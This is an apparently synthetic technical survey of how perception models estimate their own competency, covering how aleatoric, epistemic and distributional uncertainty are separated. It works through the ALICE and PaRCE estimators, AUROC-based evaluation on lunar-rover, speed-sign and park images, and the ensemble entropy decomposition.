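# Separating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Competency Estimation for Perception Systems

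## What a competency estimate is and where uncertainty comes from

A competency estimate is an estimate of the probability that a perception model's prediction for a particular input is correct. A perception model is a program that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as what terrain lies ahead, whether a shape on the road is a pedestrian, or what speed a sign allows. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) starts from the problem that nobody has the true label once such a model is in use. The estimate therefore has to come from the input, the model and its training data.

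A competency estimate can be low because the input is ambiguous, because the model fits that kind of input poorly, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and usually count the other two as epistemic. They disagree on whether an estimator should combine all three into one number or report them separately.

### From softmax output to competency

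In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) steer a ground vehicle across a simulated moon. A convolutional neural network sorts each camera view into a terrain class. The classes include smooth terrain, bumpy terrain, the edge of a crater and the inside of a crater. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) also lists terrain near a hill. The training images all show an uninhabited moon, but on the test drives the vehicle also encounters astronauts and human-made structures.

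For each view the network computes one raw score per class, $z_1$ to $z_5$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Raw scores of 6, 2, 1, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.97 for the first class and 0.03 for the other four together. The network predicts the class with the largest value, but 0.97 is not necessarily the chance that the prediction is right.

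Softmax probabilities don't reliably show whether an image fits any of the listed classes, for two reasons. First, softmax divides all the probability among those classes, so it must classify an astronaut as some mixture of terrains. Second, it keeps only the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from every score above leaves the output unchanged, even though the image now scores low for every class.

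A classifier can produce a high softmax value even when it is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, misclassified with softmax values of 83% ("typewriter keyboard") and 88% ("stone wall"). Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, a paper named after their competency estimator, found that the largest softmax value tended to be at or near one whether the image was correctly classified, misclassified or of an unfamiliar kind. On German speed-limit signs, however, softmax separated good predictions from bad about as well as anything else they tried. They argue that softmax estimates the probability of a class given the image, assuming that the image comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the output doesn't indicate when that assumption fails.

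What the vehicle needs is the probability without the extra condition. Write $X$ for the image, $f(X)$ for its true class and $\hat f(X)$ for the class that the network predicts. Pohland and Tomlin define competency as

$$\rho(X) = P\big(\hat f(X) = f(X) \mid X\big)$$

Some papers write "competence", and the older literature calls the same quantity "confidence". Rajendran and LeVine use "confidence" only for this narrow case. They define "competence" more generally, as the probability that the error stays below a tolerance $\delta$, where the user picks both $\delta$ and the error function. If the error is 0 for a right class and 1 for a wrong one, any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the formula above. They also note that the model is either right or wrong on any single image. A competency of 0.8 describes what one can infer before seeing the label, so only a large set of images can show whether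 such estimates are accurate.

### Three ways for the rover to be wrong

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, usually from noise or overlapping classes. Suppose a camera image shows the rim of a shallow crater, with smooth ground filling half the view. Careful human labellers would disagree about the image, and training on a thousand more like it would only teach the network that the labels are about equally likely. Rajendran and LeVine give the example of a red/blue classifier with a purple input, and Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe an object classifier applied to two species of flower that look alike.

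Suppose that the training set holds thousands of smooth views and a few dozen taken near hills. Many decision rules fit those few dozen images equally well but give different predictions for the next hill. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from what the model has not learned, and more hill images would shrink it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

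Distributional uncertainty arises when an input differs from the training data, as when an astronaut walks into view. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD image does not guarantee an error. The ground under the astronaut may still be smooth, and the network may still output "smooth", but the training set gives no grounds for relying on that output.

An image can also be unfamiliar as a whole, even if it contains no odd object. Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation of ordinary images, and some of the changes reduced accuracy to below 50%. The category that noise belongs to can depend on the training data. Camera grain is a source of aleatoric uncertainty if it runs through the training images, but it makes an input OOD if the network learned from clean images.

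### Two kinds of uncertainty or three

The two-way scheme has a compact Bayesian form. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. The probability of class $c$ is then an average over all the weights that the data leave plausible:

$$P(c \mid X, \mathcal D) = \int P(c \mid X, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal D)\; d\theta$$

The first factor represents aleatoric uncertainty, since the network may spread its probability over several classes even when the weights are fixed. The second represents epistemic uncertainty, which is large when the training data are compatible with many different weights. Uncertainty about the astronaut is part of the second factor rather than a separate term, because weights that give similar predictions for empty terrain may give different predictions for an astronaut.

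Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, give it one. They insert a variable $\mu$, which is a candidate list of class probabilities for the image:

$$P(c \mid X, \mathcal D) = \iint P(c \mid \mu)\; p(\mu \mid X, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal D)\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

The three factors stand for data, distributional and model uncertainty. For the crater rim, the middle factor should concentrate on a single list of class probabilities that gives smooth ground and crater edge about half each. The network then predicts with confidence that the two are about equally likely, which the paper calls a "known-unknown". For the astronaut, the middle factor should spread over every possible list, which is an "unknown-unknown". Averaging over $\mu$ gives back the first equation, so the three-way scheme refines the two-way scheme. The added distinction is meant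 to help engineers, who know to collect training data of the new kind when they detect distributional uncertainty.

The terminology is less settled than the concepts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman split epistemic uncertainty into "model uncertainty", meaning that the chosen family of functions may be wrong, and "approximation uncertainty", meaning that limited data picked out an imperfect member of that family. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) uses "approximation uncertainty" for nearly the opposite, the error of a model too simple for its data. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), a successor to *Prior Networks*, replaces "distributional uncertainty" with "knowledge uncertainty" and uses "epistemic uncertainty" as a synonym.

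| Work | Ambiguous image | Poorly fitted model | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | aleatoric | epistemic ("model" plus "approximation") | no separate term |
| Malinin and Gales | data | model | distributional |
| Rajendran and LeVine | data | model | distributional |
| Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz | aleatoric | "approximation" if the model is too simple, epistemic if examples are scarce | epistemic |
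| Rabiee and Biswas | aleatoric | epistemic | epistemic |

In the most common usage, "aleatoric" and "data" uncertainty are the same thing, and "epistemic" uncertainty covers everything that stems from what the model has not learned, including distributional uncertainty. Authors who count three kinds of uncertainty split the epistemic part into distributional uncertainty and "model uncertainty", which is the remainder.

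### What "irreducible" means

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks define as irreducible, is irreducible only for a given sensor and set of features. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz specify that more data will not help if they are collected "under the same experimental conditions". In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with identical entries have different outcomes, and data on more sales would not change that, but adding the location explains much of the difference. Conversely, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how hiding part of an image can make two cleanly separated classes overlap.

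For the rover, a depth sensor might resolve the crater rim that the camera cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data.

"Reducible" needs a similar qualification. Another million photographs of empty terrain would not reduce the network's uncertainty about astronauts. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only with data from a different source. The result is part of a wider dispute over whether the two-way split is well defined, and it is at least a good reason to name the distributional part separately.

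### How researchers score an estimator

An estimator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the model should be right on 80% of the images to which a calibrated estimator assigns 0.8. Estimators are often designed to meet a weaker standard. Pohland and Tomlin tune their estimator so that its average score on held-out images matches the model's overall accuracy on them.

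Even perfect calibration guarantees little about any one image. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, an estimator that outputs 0.9 for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Errors can also cancel out in the average. Heiss and colleagues point out that softmax values can be calibrated on average while being too low near the training data and too high far from it.

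The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. If three correctly classified images have competency scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two misclassified ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correctly classified image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but not change the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. An AUROC can be interpreted only if the two groups are specified, since a score that detects misclassified terrain may not detect astronauts.

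The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is closer to what an operator would notice. It is the share of good images that trigger the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad images (misclassified or OOD, depending on the test). For the rover, each false alarm is a needless stop.

AUROC and the false positive rate can rank methods in opposite orders. On the lunar images, Pohland and Tomlin report an AUROC of 0.91 for softmax at telling correctly classified images from misclassified ones, against 0.83 for a method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Yet the false positive rate was 1.00 for softmax and 0.41 for the distance method. Presumably more than 5% of the misclassified images had softmax values at the top of the scale, so any threshold low enough to accept the correctly classified images would have accepted those too.

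Temperature scaling, a popular calibration technique, divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax. With more than two classes, it can change how inputs rank against one another, although Heiss and colleagues write that standard calibration techniques cannot. In Pohland and Tomlin's tests on a set of park photographs, temperature scaling raised the AUROC for correct versus misclassified images from 0.67 to 0.87, but lowered the AUROC for correct versus OOD images from 0.69 to 0.56.

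### Questions for a system's designer

The definition of competency leaves open how to estimate it. Softmax is at best part of the answer, and accounting for the astronaut example requires something else.

A planner that must choose immediately between driving on and backing up may need only one probability that combines the sources of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian argument, and reply that a system can often postpone the decision or gather information first, in which case the source matters. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz add that aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different quantities in different units, so it isn't obvious how to add them up.

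The choice also affects explanations. A region map marks how much each area of an image contributes to low competency, and *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) compares several methods for producing these maps on the lunar images. A gradient-based method did well when the unfamiliar structures looked very different from the moon, and worse when dark structures blended into the background. Each map explains only one score, so if the rover's camera captures a crater rim and an astronaut together, a map of ambiguity and a map of unfamiliarity should highlight different areas. It is an open question what a map of the combined score would show.

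## Scores that combine all sources into one probability

A softmax value is a probability conditional on the image coming from the training distribution. One way to remove the condition is to multiply the softmax value by an estimate of the probability that the image comes from that distribution. Rajendran and LeVine built an estimator on this idea in 2019, and Pohland and Tomlin built PaRCE on it in 2024. Each outputs one number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be low for the crater rim, the hill and the astronaut.

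### The lower bound

Let $I$ be the event that image $X$ is in-distribution, and let "right" mean that the network predicts the true class. Every image is either in-distribution or OOD, so competency splits into a sum:

$$\rho(X) = P(\text{right}\mid X, I)\,P(I\mid X) \;+\; P(\text{right}\mid X, \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I\mid X)$$

Training images, and held-out images like them, give an engineer some way of estimating $P(\text{right}\mid X, I)$ and $P(I\mid X)$. They contain no evidence about $P(\text{right}\mid X, \text{not } I)$, the chance of being right on an OOD input. Both estimators therefore drop the product that contains it. Since that product can't be negative, what remains is a lower bound:

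$$\rho(X) \;\ge\; P(\text{right}\mid X, I)\,P(I\mid X)$$

The dropped product can be large. Suppose an astronaut is standing on smooth ground. The network would label the ground correctly with probability 0.97 if the view were in-distribution, but the probability that it is in-distribution is only 0.20. The bound is then 0.97 × 0.20, or about 0.19. If the network is right about the ground in 70% of such OOD views, the dropped product is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the true competency is about 0.75. A rover that relied on the bound would treat a label that is usually right as unreliable.

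The bound is tight for familiar images, because the dropped product can't exceed $P(\text{not } I\mid X)$, which is small for them. It is also tight for OOD images that belong to none of the network's classes. Pohland and Tomlin test their method on German speed-limit signs, with limits of 30 km/h and higher in the training set and a limit of 20 in the OOD images. The network can't output "20", so it is wrong on all of the OOD signs and the dropped product is zero.

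The inequality holds for the true probabilities, but the score is computed from estimates. If a network gives 0.97 to a class whose true probability is 0.60, and the familiarity estimate is 0.99, the product is 0.96. That is well above the true competency unless the image is in fact very likely to be OOD. So the score tends to be cautious, but it isn't guaranteed to be cautious on a particular image.

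$P(I\mid X)$ is also hard to estimate because, by Bayes' rule, it depends on how often the rover meets unfamiliar scenes and on what those scenes look like. Suppose a view is 50 times more likely to come up among unfamiliar scenes than among familiar ones. If one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, the view is still in-distribution with probability 0.95, but if half of all scenes are unfamiliar, that probability drops to 0.02. ALICE and PaRCE measure how unusual the image is compared with familiar images and treat the result as the in-distribution probability, without using the frequency or appearance of unfamiliar scenes.

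### ALICE

ALICE (Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation), Rajendran and LeVine's version of the product, estimates the probability that the network's error on an input stays below the tolerance $\delta$. A model is $\delta$-$\varepsilon$ competent on an input if that probability is greater than a risk threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, a rover would act on a terrain label only if the chance of a tolerable error were above 0.9. The two symbols come from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, but the score doesn't depend on it.

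Once the network has produced its output for an image, one can work out what its error would be under each possible true class. Let $E_c(X)$ be the error if the true class is $c$. The ALICE score is then

$$\hat\rho_\delta(X) = \hat P(I\mid X)\,\sum_c \mathbf 1\big[E_c(X)<\delta\big]\;\hat P(c\mid X, I)$$

The factor $\hat P(I\mid X)$ represents distributional uncertainty. To compute it, ALICE treats the network's internal activations as features and measures the Mahalanobis distance between the image's features and those of familiar images. This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a feature 6 away from its average counts as 3 if its standard deviation is 2. The full formula also accounts for correlations between features. A survival function then converts the distance into the share of familiar images that lie farther out. An image of an astronaut that is far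 from everything in the training set gets a value near 0. An ordinary image at the median distance gets about 0.5, which is reasonable as a rank but too low as a probability of being in-distribution.

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ represents model uncertainty. It is 1 for each class under which the network's error would be tolerable and 0 for the rest. The class probabilities $\hat P(c\mid X, I)$ represent data uncertainty and come from a transfer classifier rather than the network's softmax. A transfer classifier is a simpler model, such as a logistic regression, trained to predict the same labels from the network's features.

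The indicator is useful when some mistakes matter less than others. Suppose calling bumpy ground "smooth" counts as an error of 0.2, and calling the inside of a crater "smooth" counts as 1. The network outputs "smooth", and the transfer classifier gives probabilities of 0.50 to smooth ground, 0.35 to bumpy ground and 0.15 to the inside of a crater. With $\delta = 0.5$, the indicator keeps smooth and bumpy ground, and the sum is 0.85. With $\delta = 0.1$, it keeps only smooth ground, and the sum is 0.50.

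Competency in the narrow sense uses the 0-1 error, where every wrong class counts as 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the indicator then keeps only the class $\hat c$ that the network predicted, and the score shrinks to

$$\hat\rho(X) = \hat P(I\mid X)\;\hat P(\hat c\mid X, I)$$

The network's output now enters the formula only through its choice of class. A modelling mistake lowers the score only if the transfer classifier gives that class a low probability. If the network predicts "smooth" with a softmax value of 0.97 and the transfer classifier gives smooth ground 0.30, the score is at most 0.30, which is a useful warning. If the transfer classifier makes the same mistake and gives smooth ground 0.95, the score can be as high as 0.95. Shared mistakes are quite likely, because the transfer classifier's only input is the network's features. When those features don't separate a dark shadow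 from a crater, neither model can distinguish them.

Rajendran and LeVine tested ALICE with unbalanced classes, with OOD inputs and with poorly trained networks. On collections of small images such as CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they report that it predicts competence better than both the softmax value and Trust Score, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. ALICE's advantage is less consistent under the 0-1 error, where Trust Score sometimes does better. This fits the algebra, since the indicator there no longer distinguishes between degrees of error.

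*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* uses a formula similar to this reduced one. It multiplies a class probability, which comes from a logistic regression on the network's features, by an in-distribution probability, which a second logistic regression computes from the Mahalanobis distances to all the classes. PaRCE keeps the product but replaces both factors.

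### PaRCE

PaRCE (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation) uses the classifier's softmax values for the class probability and an autoencoder for the in-distribution probability. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Pohland and Tomlin train one on the same images as the classifier. The compressing half has the classifier's architecture and the rebuilding half reverses it, which ties the short list to the features that the classifier relies on. The reconstruction loss $\ell(X)$ measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. If the autoencoder was trained only on images of empty terrain, it will probably rebuild an astronaut poorly, which raises the loss.

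Some familiar images are harder to rebuild than others. A crater edge, for example, may have more detail than a plain. Pohland and Tomlin therefore run the autoencoder on a holdout set, made up of images from the training distribution that the classifier has not seen. For each class $c$ they fit a normal distribution to the losses, with mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$. The competency score is

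$$\hat\rho(X) = \hat p_{\hat c}\,\sum_c \hat p_c\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(X)-2m_c}{s_c}-z\right)\right]$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the softmax value of class $c$ and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The sum is the estimate of $P(I\mid X)$.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the loss of $X$ exceeds the loss of a randomly chosen familiar image of class $c$ by less than $m_c + z s_c$. This probability is close to 1 when the loss of $X$ is small, falls to one half at a loss of $2m_c + z s_c$, and approaches 0 as the loss grows further. The constant $z$ is the same for all classes, and a larger $z$ keeps the probability high for larger losses.

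For example, suppose an astronaut is standing in the view, and the network assigns softmax values to only two classes, 0.90 for smooth ground and 0.10 for a crater edge. The loss for this image is 18. Holdout images of smooth ground have a mean loss of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, holdout images of crater edges have a mean loss of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, and $z = -2$.

For smooth ground, the number inside $\Phi$ is (18 − 20)/2 + 2 = 1, and the bracket is 1 − 0.841 = 0.159. For the crater edge, it is (18 − 24)/3 + 2 = 0, and the bracket is 0.5. Weighting the two brackets by their softmax values gives an in-distribution probability of 0.90 × 0.159 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.193. Multiplying this by the top softmax value gives a competency score of 0.90 × 0.193 = 0.174.

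| View | Softmax (smooth, edge) | Loss | In-distribution probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty terrain | 0.90, 0.10 | 11 | 0.993 | 0.894 |
| Astronaut | 0.90, 0.10 | 18 | 0.193 | 0.174 |
| Astronaut, ambiguous ground | 0.60, 0.40 | 18 | 0.295 | 0.177 |

The last row differs from the one above it only in the softmax values. The ground is much harder to classify, yet the score is slightly higher. The top softmax value drops from 0.90 to 0.60, but the in-distribution probability rises from 0.193 to 0.295 because more weight goes to the crater edge class, for which a loss of 18 is less unusual. The softmax values enter both factors, so the factor meant to measure unfamiliarity also changes with ambiguity.

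There is also a logical problem behind this. The argument for the bound is that softmax gives class probabilities only for in-distribution images, but the derivation of $P(I\mid X)$ assumes that softmax gives accurate class probabilities for any image. This does little harm if the loss is far too high for every class, because all the brackets are then near 0 and the weights hardly matter. The problem matters for borderline images such as the ones in the table.

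Pohland and Tomlin write that PaRCE captures model uncertainty along with the other two kinds, but no factor in the score measures it separately. They treat the autoencoder's loss as a proxy for how well the classifier's features capture an image, so a poorly learned feature should raise the loss. Comparing each loss with the holdout losses for the same class partly undoes this. If the training set has only a few dozen images of hills, the autoencoder will probably reconstruct new ones badly, including those in the holdout set. That raises the mean loss for the class, so a high loss on the next hill looks normal. Any remaining sign of model uncertainty about the rare class comes mainly from the softmax values, which are unreliable for the reasons that motivated the method.

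### What the choice of z corrects

Pohland and Tomlin adjust $z$ in steps of 0.05 to match the average score to the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set. They do no other calibration.

Raising $z$ makes the same loss lower the score less. With a very large $z$, every bracket is 1 and the score equals the top softmax value. The score can't exceed that value for any $z$, so tuning $z$ can correct a classifier that is overconfident on average but not one that is underconfident.

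The in-distribution factor ends up correcting for the classifier's overconfidence. Suppose the top softmax value averages 0.97 on the holdout set and the classifier is right 90% of the time. The in-distribution factor then has to average about 0.93 for the product to match that accuracy. But every holdout image is in-distribution by construction, so the factor should be 1 for all of them. An engineer who looked at the factor separately would wrongly conclude that these images were slightly unfamiliar. Correcting the class probabilities before the multiplication would avoid this, as the calibrated logistic regression in the earlier product is meant to do.

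A match between averages can also hide large errors on a rare class. If hills make up 2% of the holdout set, and the score averages 0.9 on them but the classifier gets only half of them right, the overall average is off by just 0.008. The procedure does not calibrate scores for OOD images, so a score of 0.3 on an image of an astronaut need not mean that the network is right 30% of the time on such images.

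### Results on unfamiliar scenes

Pohland and Tomlin compare PaRCE with eleven other methods on the lunar images, the speed-limit signs, and a set of park photographs. The park training images show forest and grass, and the park OOD images show the area around a pavilion. The three test groups are correctly classified in-distribution images, misclassified in-distribution images, and OOD images. The table gives AUROC values for the lunar and park sets. "Mahalanobis" and "nearest neighbours" are distance-based OOD detectors.

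| Method | Lunar: correct vs misclassified | Lunar: correct vs OOD | Park: correct vs misclassified | Park: correct vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

PaRCE is the best of these methods at detecting OOD images. Its lead is large on the lunar set, where a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images also flags 8% of correctly classified images with PaRCE and 37% with nearest neighbours. On the park set, PaRCE's AUROC of 0.98 is about the same as that of the distance methods, but it raises fewer false alarms than nearest neighbours (3% against 10%).

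PaRCE is weaker at detecting ordinary mistakes. On the lunar set, softmax does better, as does an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks), which has an AUROC of 0.93. When set to catch 95% of the misclassified images, the ensemble also flags 28% of the correctly classified ones, while PaRCE flags 59%. On the park set, PaRCE is barely better than chance at this task, with an AUROC of 0.58. Temperature scaling is better at detecting mistakes there but weak where PaRCE is strong, so neither score would suit a vehicle that needs both abilities.

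PaRCE does worse than softmax at finding mistakes in the park, even though softmax is one of its factors. This is probably because the other factor, the in-distribution probability, varies among familiar images in ways that have little to do with whether the classifier is right. Suppose a correctly classified image has a softmax value of 0.99 and a misclassified one has 0.95, so that softmax alone ranks them correctly. If the correctly classified image contains a lot of fine foliage and gets an in-distribution probability of 0.90, while the misclassified one gets 0.98, the products are 0.89 and 0.93, and the order is reversed. When most softmax values are close to 1, even small variations in the in-distribution probability can decide the ranking.

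The speed-limit signs left less room for improvement. Softmax alone reaches 0.97 for correct versus misclassified signs and 0.94 for correct versus OOD signs, and temperature scaling matches it on both. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off, reaches 0.94 and 0.93 but takes almost seven seconds per image. The ensemble reaches 0.90 on both tasks. A score with a separate familiarity factor helps less on a data set where unfamiliar images already produce lower softmax values.

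PaRCE is fast enough for a moving vehicle. It takes about 0.03 seconds per lunar image, compared with 0.07 for the ensemble and 0.27 for Monte Carlo dropout. Softmax takes 0.0001 seconds because the classifier computes it anyway.

These tests count a low score on any OOD image as a success. That standard is right for the 20 km/h signs, which the network always misclassifies, but debatable for the lunar images, where the true competency may be high despite the astronaut. An AUROC of 0.99 between correct and OOD images shows that PaRCE detects unfamiliar scenes, but not that its score equals the network's chance of classifying them correctly.

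In the lunar results, a single score seems to be enough to tell the sources apart, but this depends on the data. PaRCE separates misclassified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.99. In their navigation paper, Pohland and Tomlin report scores near 1 for almost all correctly classified images, between 0.3 and 1.0 for almost all misclassified ones, and below 0.3 for most OOD images. A low score in this dataset therefore usually means an unfamiliar object. With five classes, the top softmax value can't fall below 0.2 and is usually far higher, so only the in-distribution factor can push a score close to 0. Astronauts and buildings are hard to reconstruct, so it gives them very low scores. An unfamiliar object that blends into the terrain would produce a moderate reconstruction loss and a score in the same range as an ambiguous view of a crater.

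### Results on altered images

For a second test, Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of in-distribution images, with six settings for each property. They left out blurriness and sharpness, which often had little effect on accuracy. They grouped the alterations by whether the classifier's accuracy was high (at least 90%), medium (50% to 90%) or low (below 50%). A good score should be highest for the high-accuracy alterations and lowest for the low-accuracy ones.

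PaRCE scores highest in most comparisons. For separating high-accuracy from low-accuracy alterations, its AUROC is 0.83 on the lunar set, 0.87 on the signs and 0.87 on the park set, compared with 0.68, 0.81 and 0.70 for the best other method on each set. The results are closer for separating medium from low accuracy. PaRCE leads on the lunar set with 0.73, ties with two other methods at 0.77 on the signs, and is slightly behind KL-Matching on the park set, with 0.57 to 0.60. KL-Matching compares the softmax output with the typical output for each class.

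The altered signs are a good reason not to rely on a familiarity score alone. Nearest neighbours, which did so well at recognising the pavilion, has an AUROC of 0.23 for separating high-accuracy from low-accuracy alterations of the signs. That is much worse than chance, so it usually rates the badly degraded signs as more familiar than the readable ones. Reconstruction loss did better, at least when combined with softmax.

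This test sorts whole alterations into groups, which limits what the AUROC can show about single images. Suppose the classifier gets 40% of images right under a low-accuracy alteration and 95% right under a high-accuracy one. An oracle that gave 1 to every correctly classified image and 0 to every misclassified one would predict success perfectly, but its AUROC between the two groups would be only about 0.78. PaRCE scores higher than that because it responds to the alteration itself. The test therefore measures whether a score follows the average effect of an alteration such as heavy noise, not whether it identifies the images that the classifier got wrong because of the noise.

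The same fact explains some of PaRCE's false alarms. To catch 95% of the images with low-accuracy alterations, it must flag 68% to 77% of those with high-accuracy alterations, depending on the data set. Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, since the low-accuracy group includes images that the classifier gets right. Even so, a rover that stopped at this threshold would often stop for images it can classify correctly.

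All of these PaRCE figures come from the people who designed the score. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) uses PaRCE to measure competency and tries to explain low scores. This is evidence that the score is in use, but it does not test the score independently.

### Two images with the same score

Multiplying the two probabilities loses information even if both estimates are perfect. Suppose image A shows the rim of a shallow crater. The view is ordinary, with an in-distribution probability of 0.98, but the predicted class has a probability of only 0.55. Image B shows what looks like smooth ground, with an odd shape near the horizon. Its predicted class has a probability of 0.98 if the view is in-distribution, but the probability that the view is in-distribution is only 0.55. Both images get a score of 0.539.

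One of Pohland and Tomlin's planners for the rover uses only the whole-image score. When the score falls below a threshold, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns. This planner would treat A and B the same way, but an engineer reviewing the drive afterwards would want to distinguish them, because more training images of the same kind would help only with B. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* lists combining the sources into a single score as a limitation and suggests separating them in future work.

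The lower bound is also much looser for image B than for image A. The dropped product is at most 0.02 for image A, so the true competency lies between 0.539 and 0.559. For image B the dropped product could be as large as 0.45, so the network's probability of being right could be 0.54 or 0.98 and the score would be the same.

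## Separating the sources by disagreement among several models

The crater rim and the odd shape on the horizon both scored 0.539 because different factors can have the same product. One way to separate the sources of uncertainty is to compare several models' predictions for the same image. Suppose ten networks have learned the same terrain classes. If all ten give "smooth" a probability of about 0.55, the view is probably ambiguous. If five give it 0.95 and five give it 0.15, the average is still 0.55, but the training data evidently didn't determine the answer.

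### Several predictions for one image

An engineer builds an ensemble by training the same architecture several times on the same images, starting from different random weights each time. This produces different networks that fit the training set about equally well. They tend to agree on images similar to the training images, where the data constrained their predictions, but can differ on others.

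Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout sets a random subset of the network's activations to zero at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run on the same image uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different prediction. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a dropout rate of 20%.

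Both methods coarsely approximate the Bayesian average over all weights that are plausible given the data. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to five or ten members. An ensemble this small will often miss the less likely predictions.

Making $N$ predictions requires $N$ forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the image through a network. An ensemble of ten also requires ten training runs and enough memory for ten sets of weights. Monte Carlo dropout requires only one training run and one set of weights, but it doesn't reduce the number of forward passes needed while the vehicle is moving, and it was slower than the ensemble in Pohland and Tomlin's lunar tests.

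### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when both are equally likely.

Now let $p_i$ be the prediction of member $i$ and $q$ the average of all $N$ predictions. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

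$$\underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sum_c p_{i,c}\,\ln\frac{p_{i,c}}{q_c}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it is high when each member's prediction is uncertain. The epistemic estimate is the average divergence of those predictions from their mean, which is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. In practice, one computes the epistemic estimate by subtracting the aleatoric estimate from the total uncertainty.

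Information theorists call the difference mutual information. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction, mutual information is how much knowing which member we picked reduces the uncertainty about the label. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes it as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the model's parameters.

Three ensembles, each with two members, show how the split works. Each prediction lists the probabilities of smooth ground and a crater edge.

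| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so any score computed from the average alone would be the same for all three. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), that suggests a real crater rim, and more images of the same kind won't remove the uncertainty. If the members predict different classes with certainty, that suggests a gap in the training data. In the last row, each member's prediction is somewhat uncertain, with an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 comes from the disagreement between members.

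### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of this decomposition but doubt that its terms measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and check whether the epistemic term has them.

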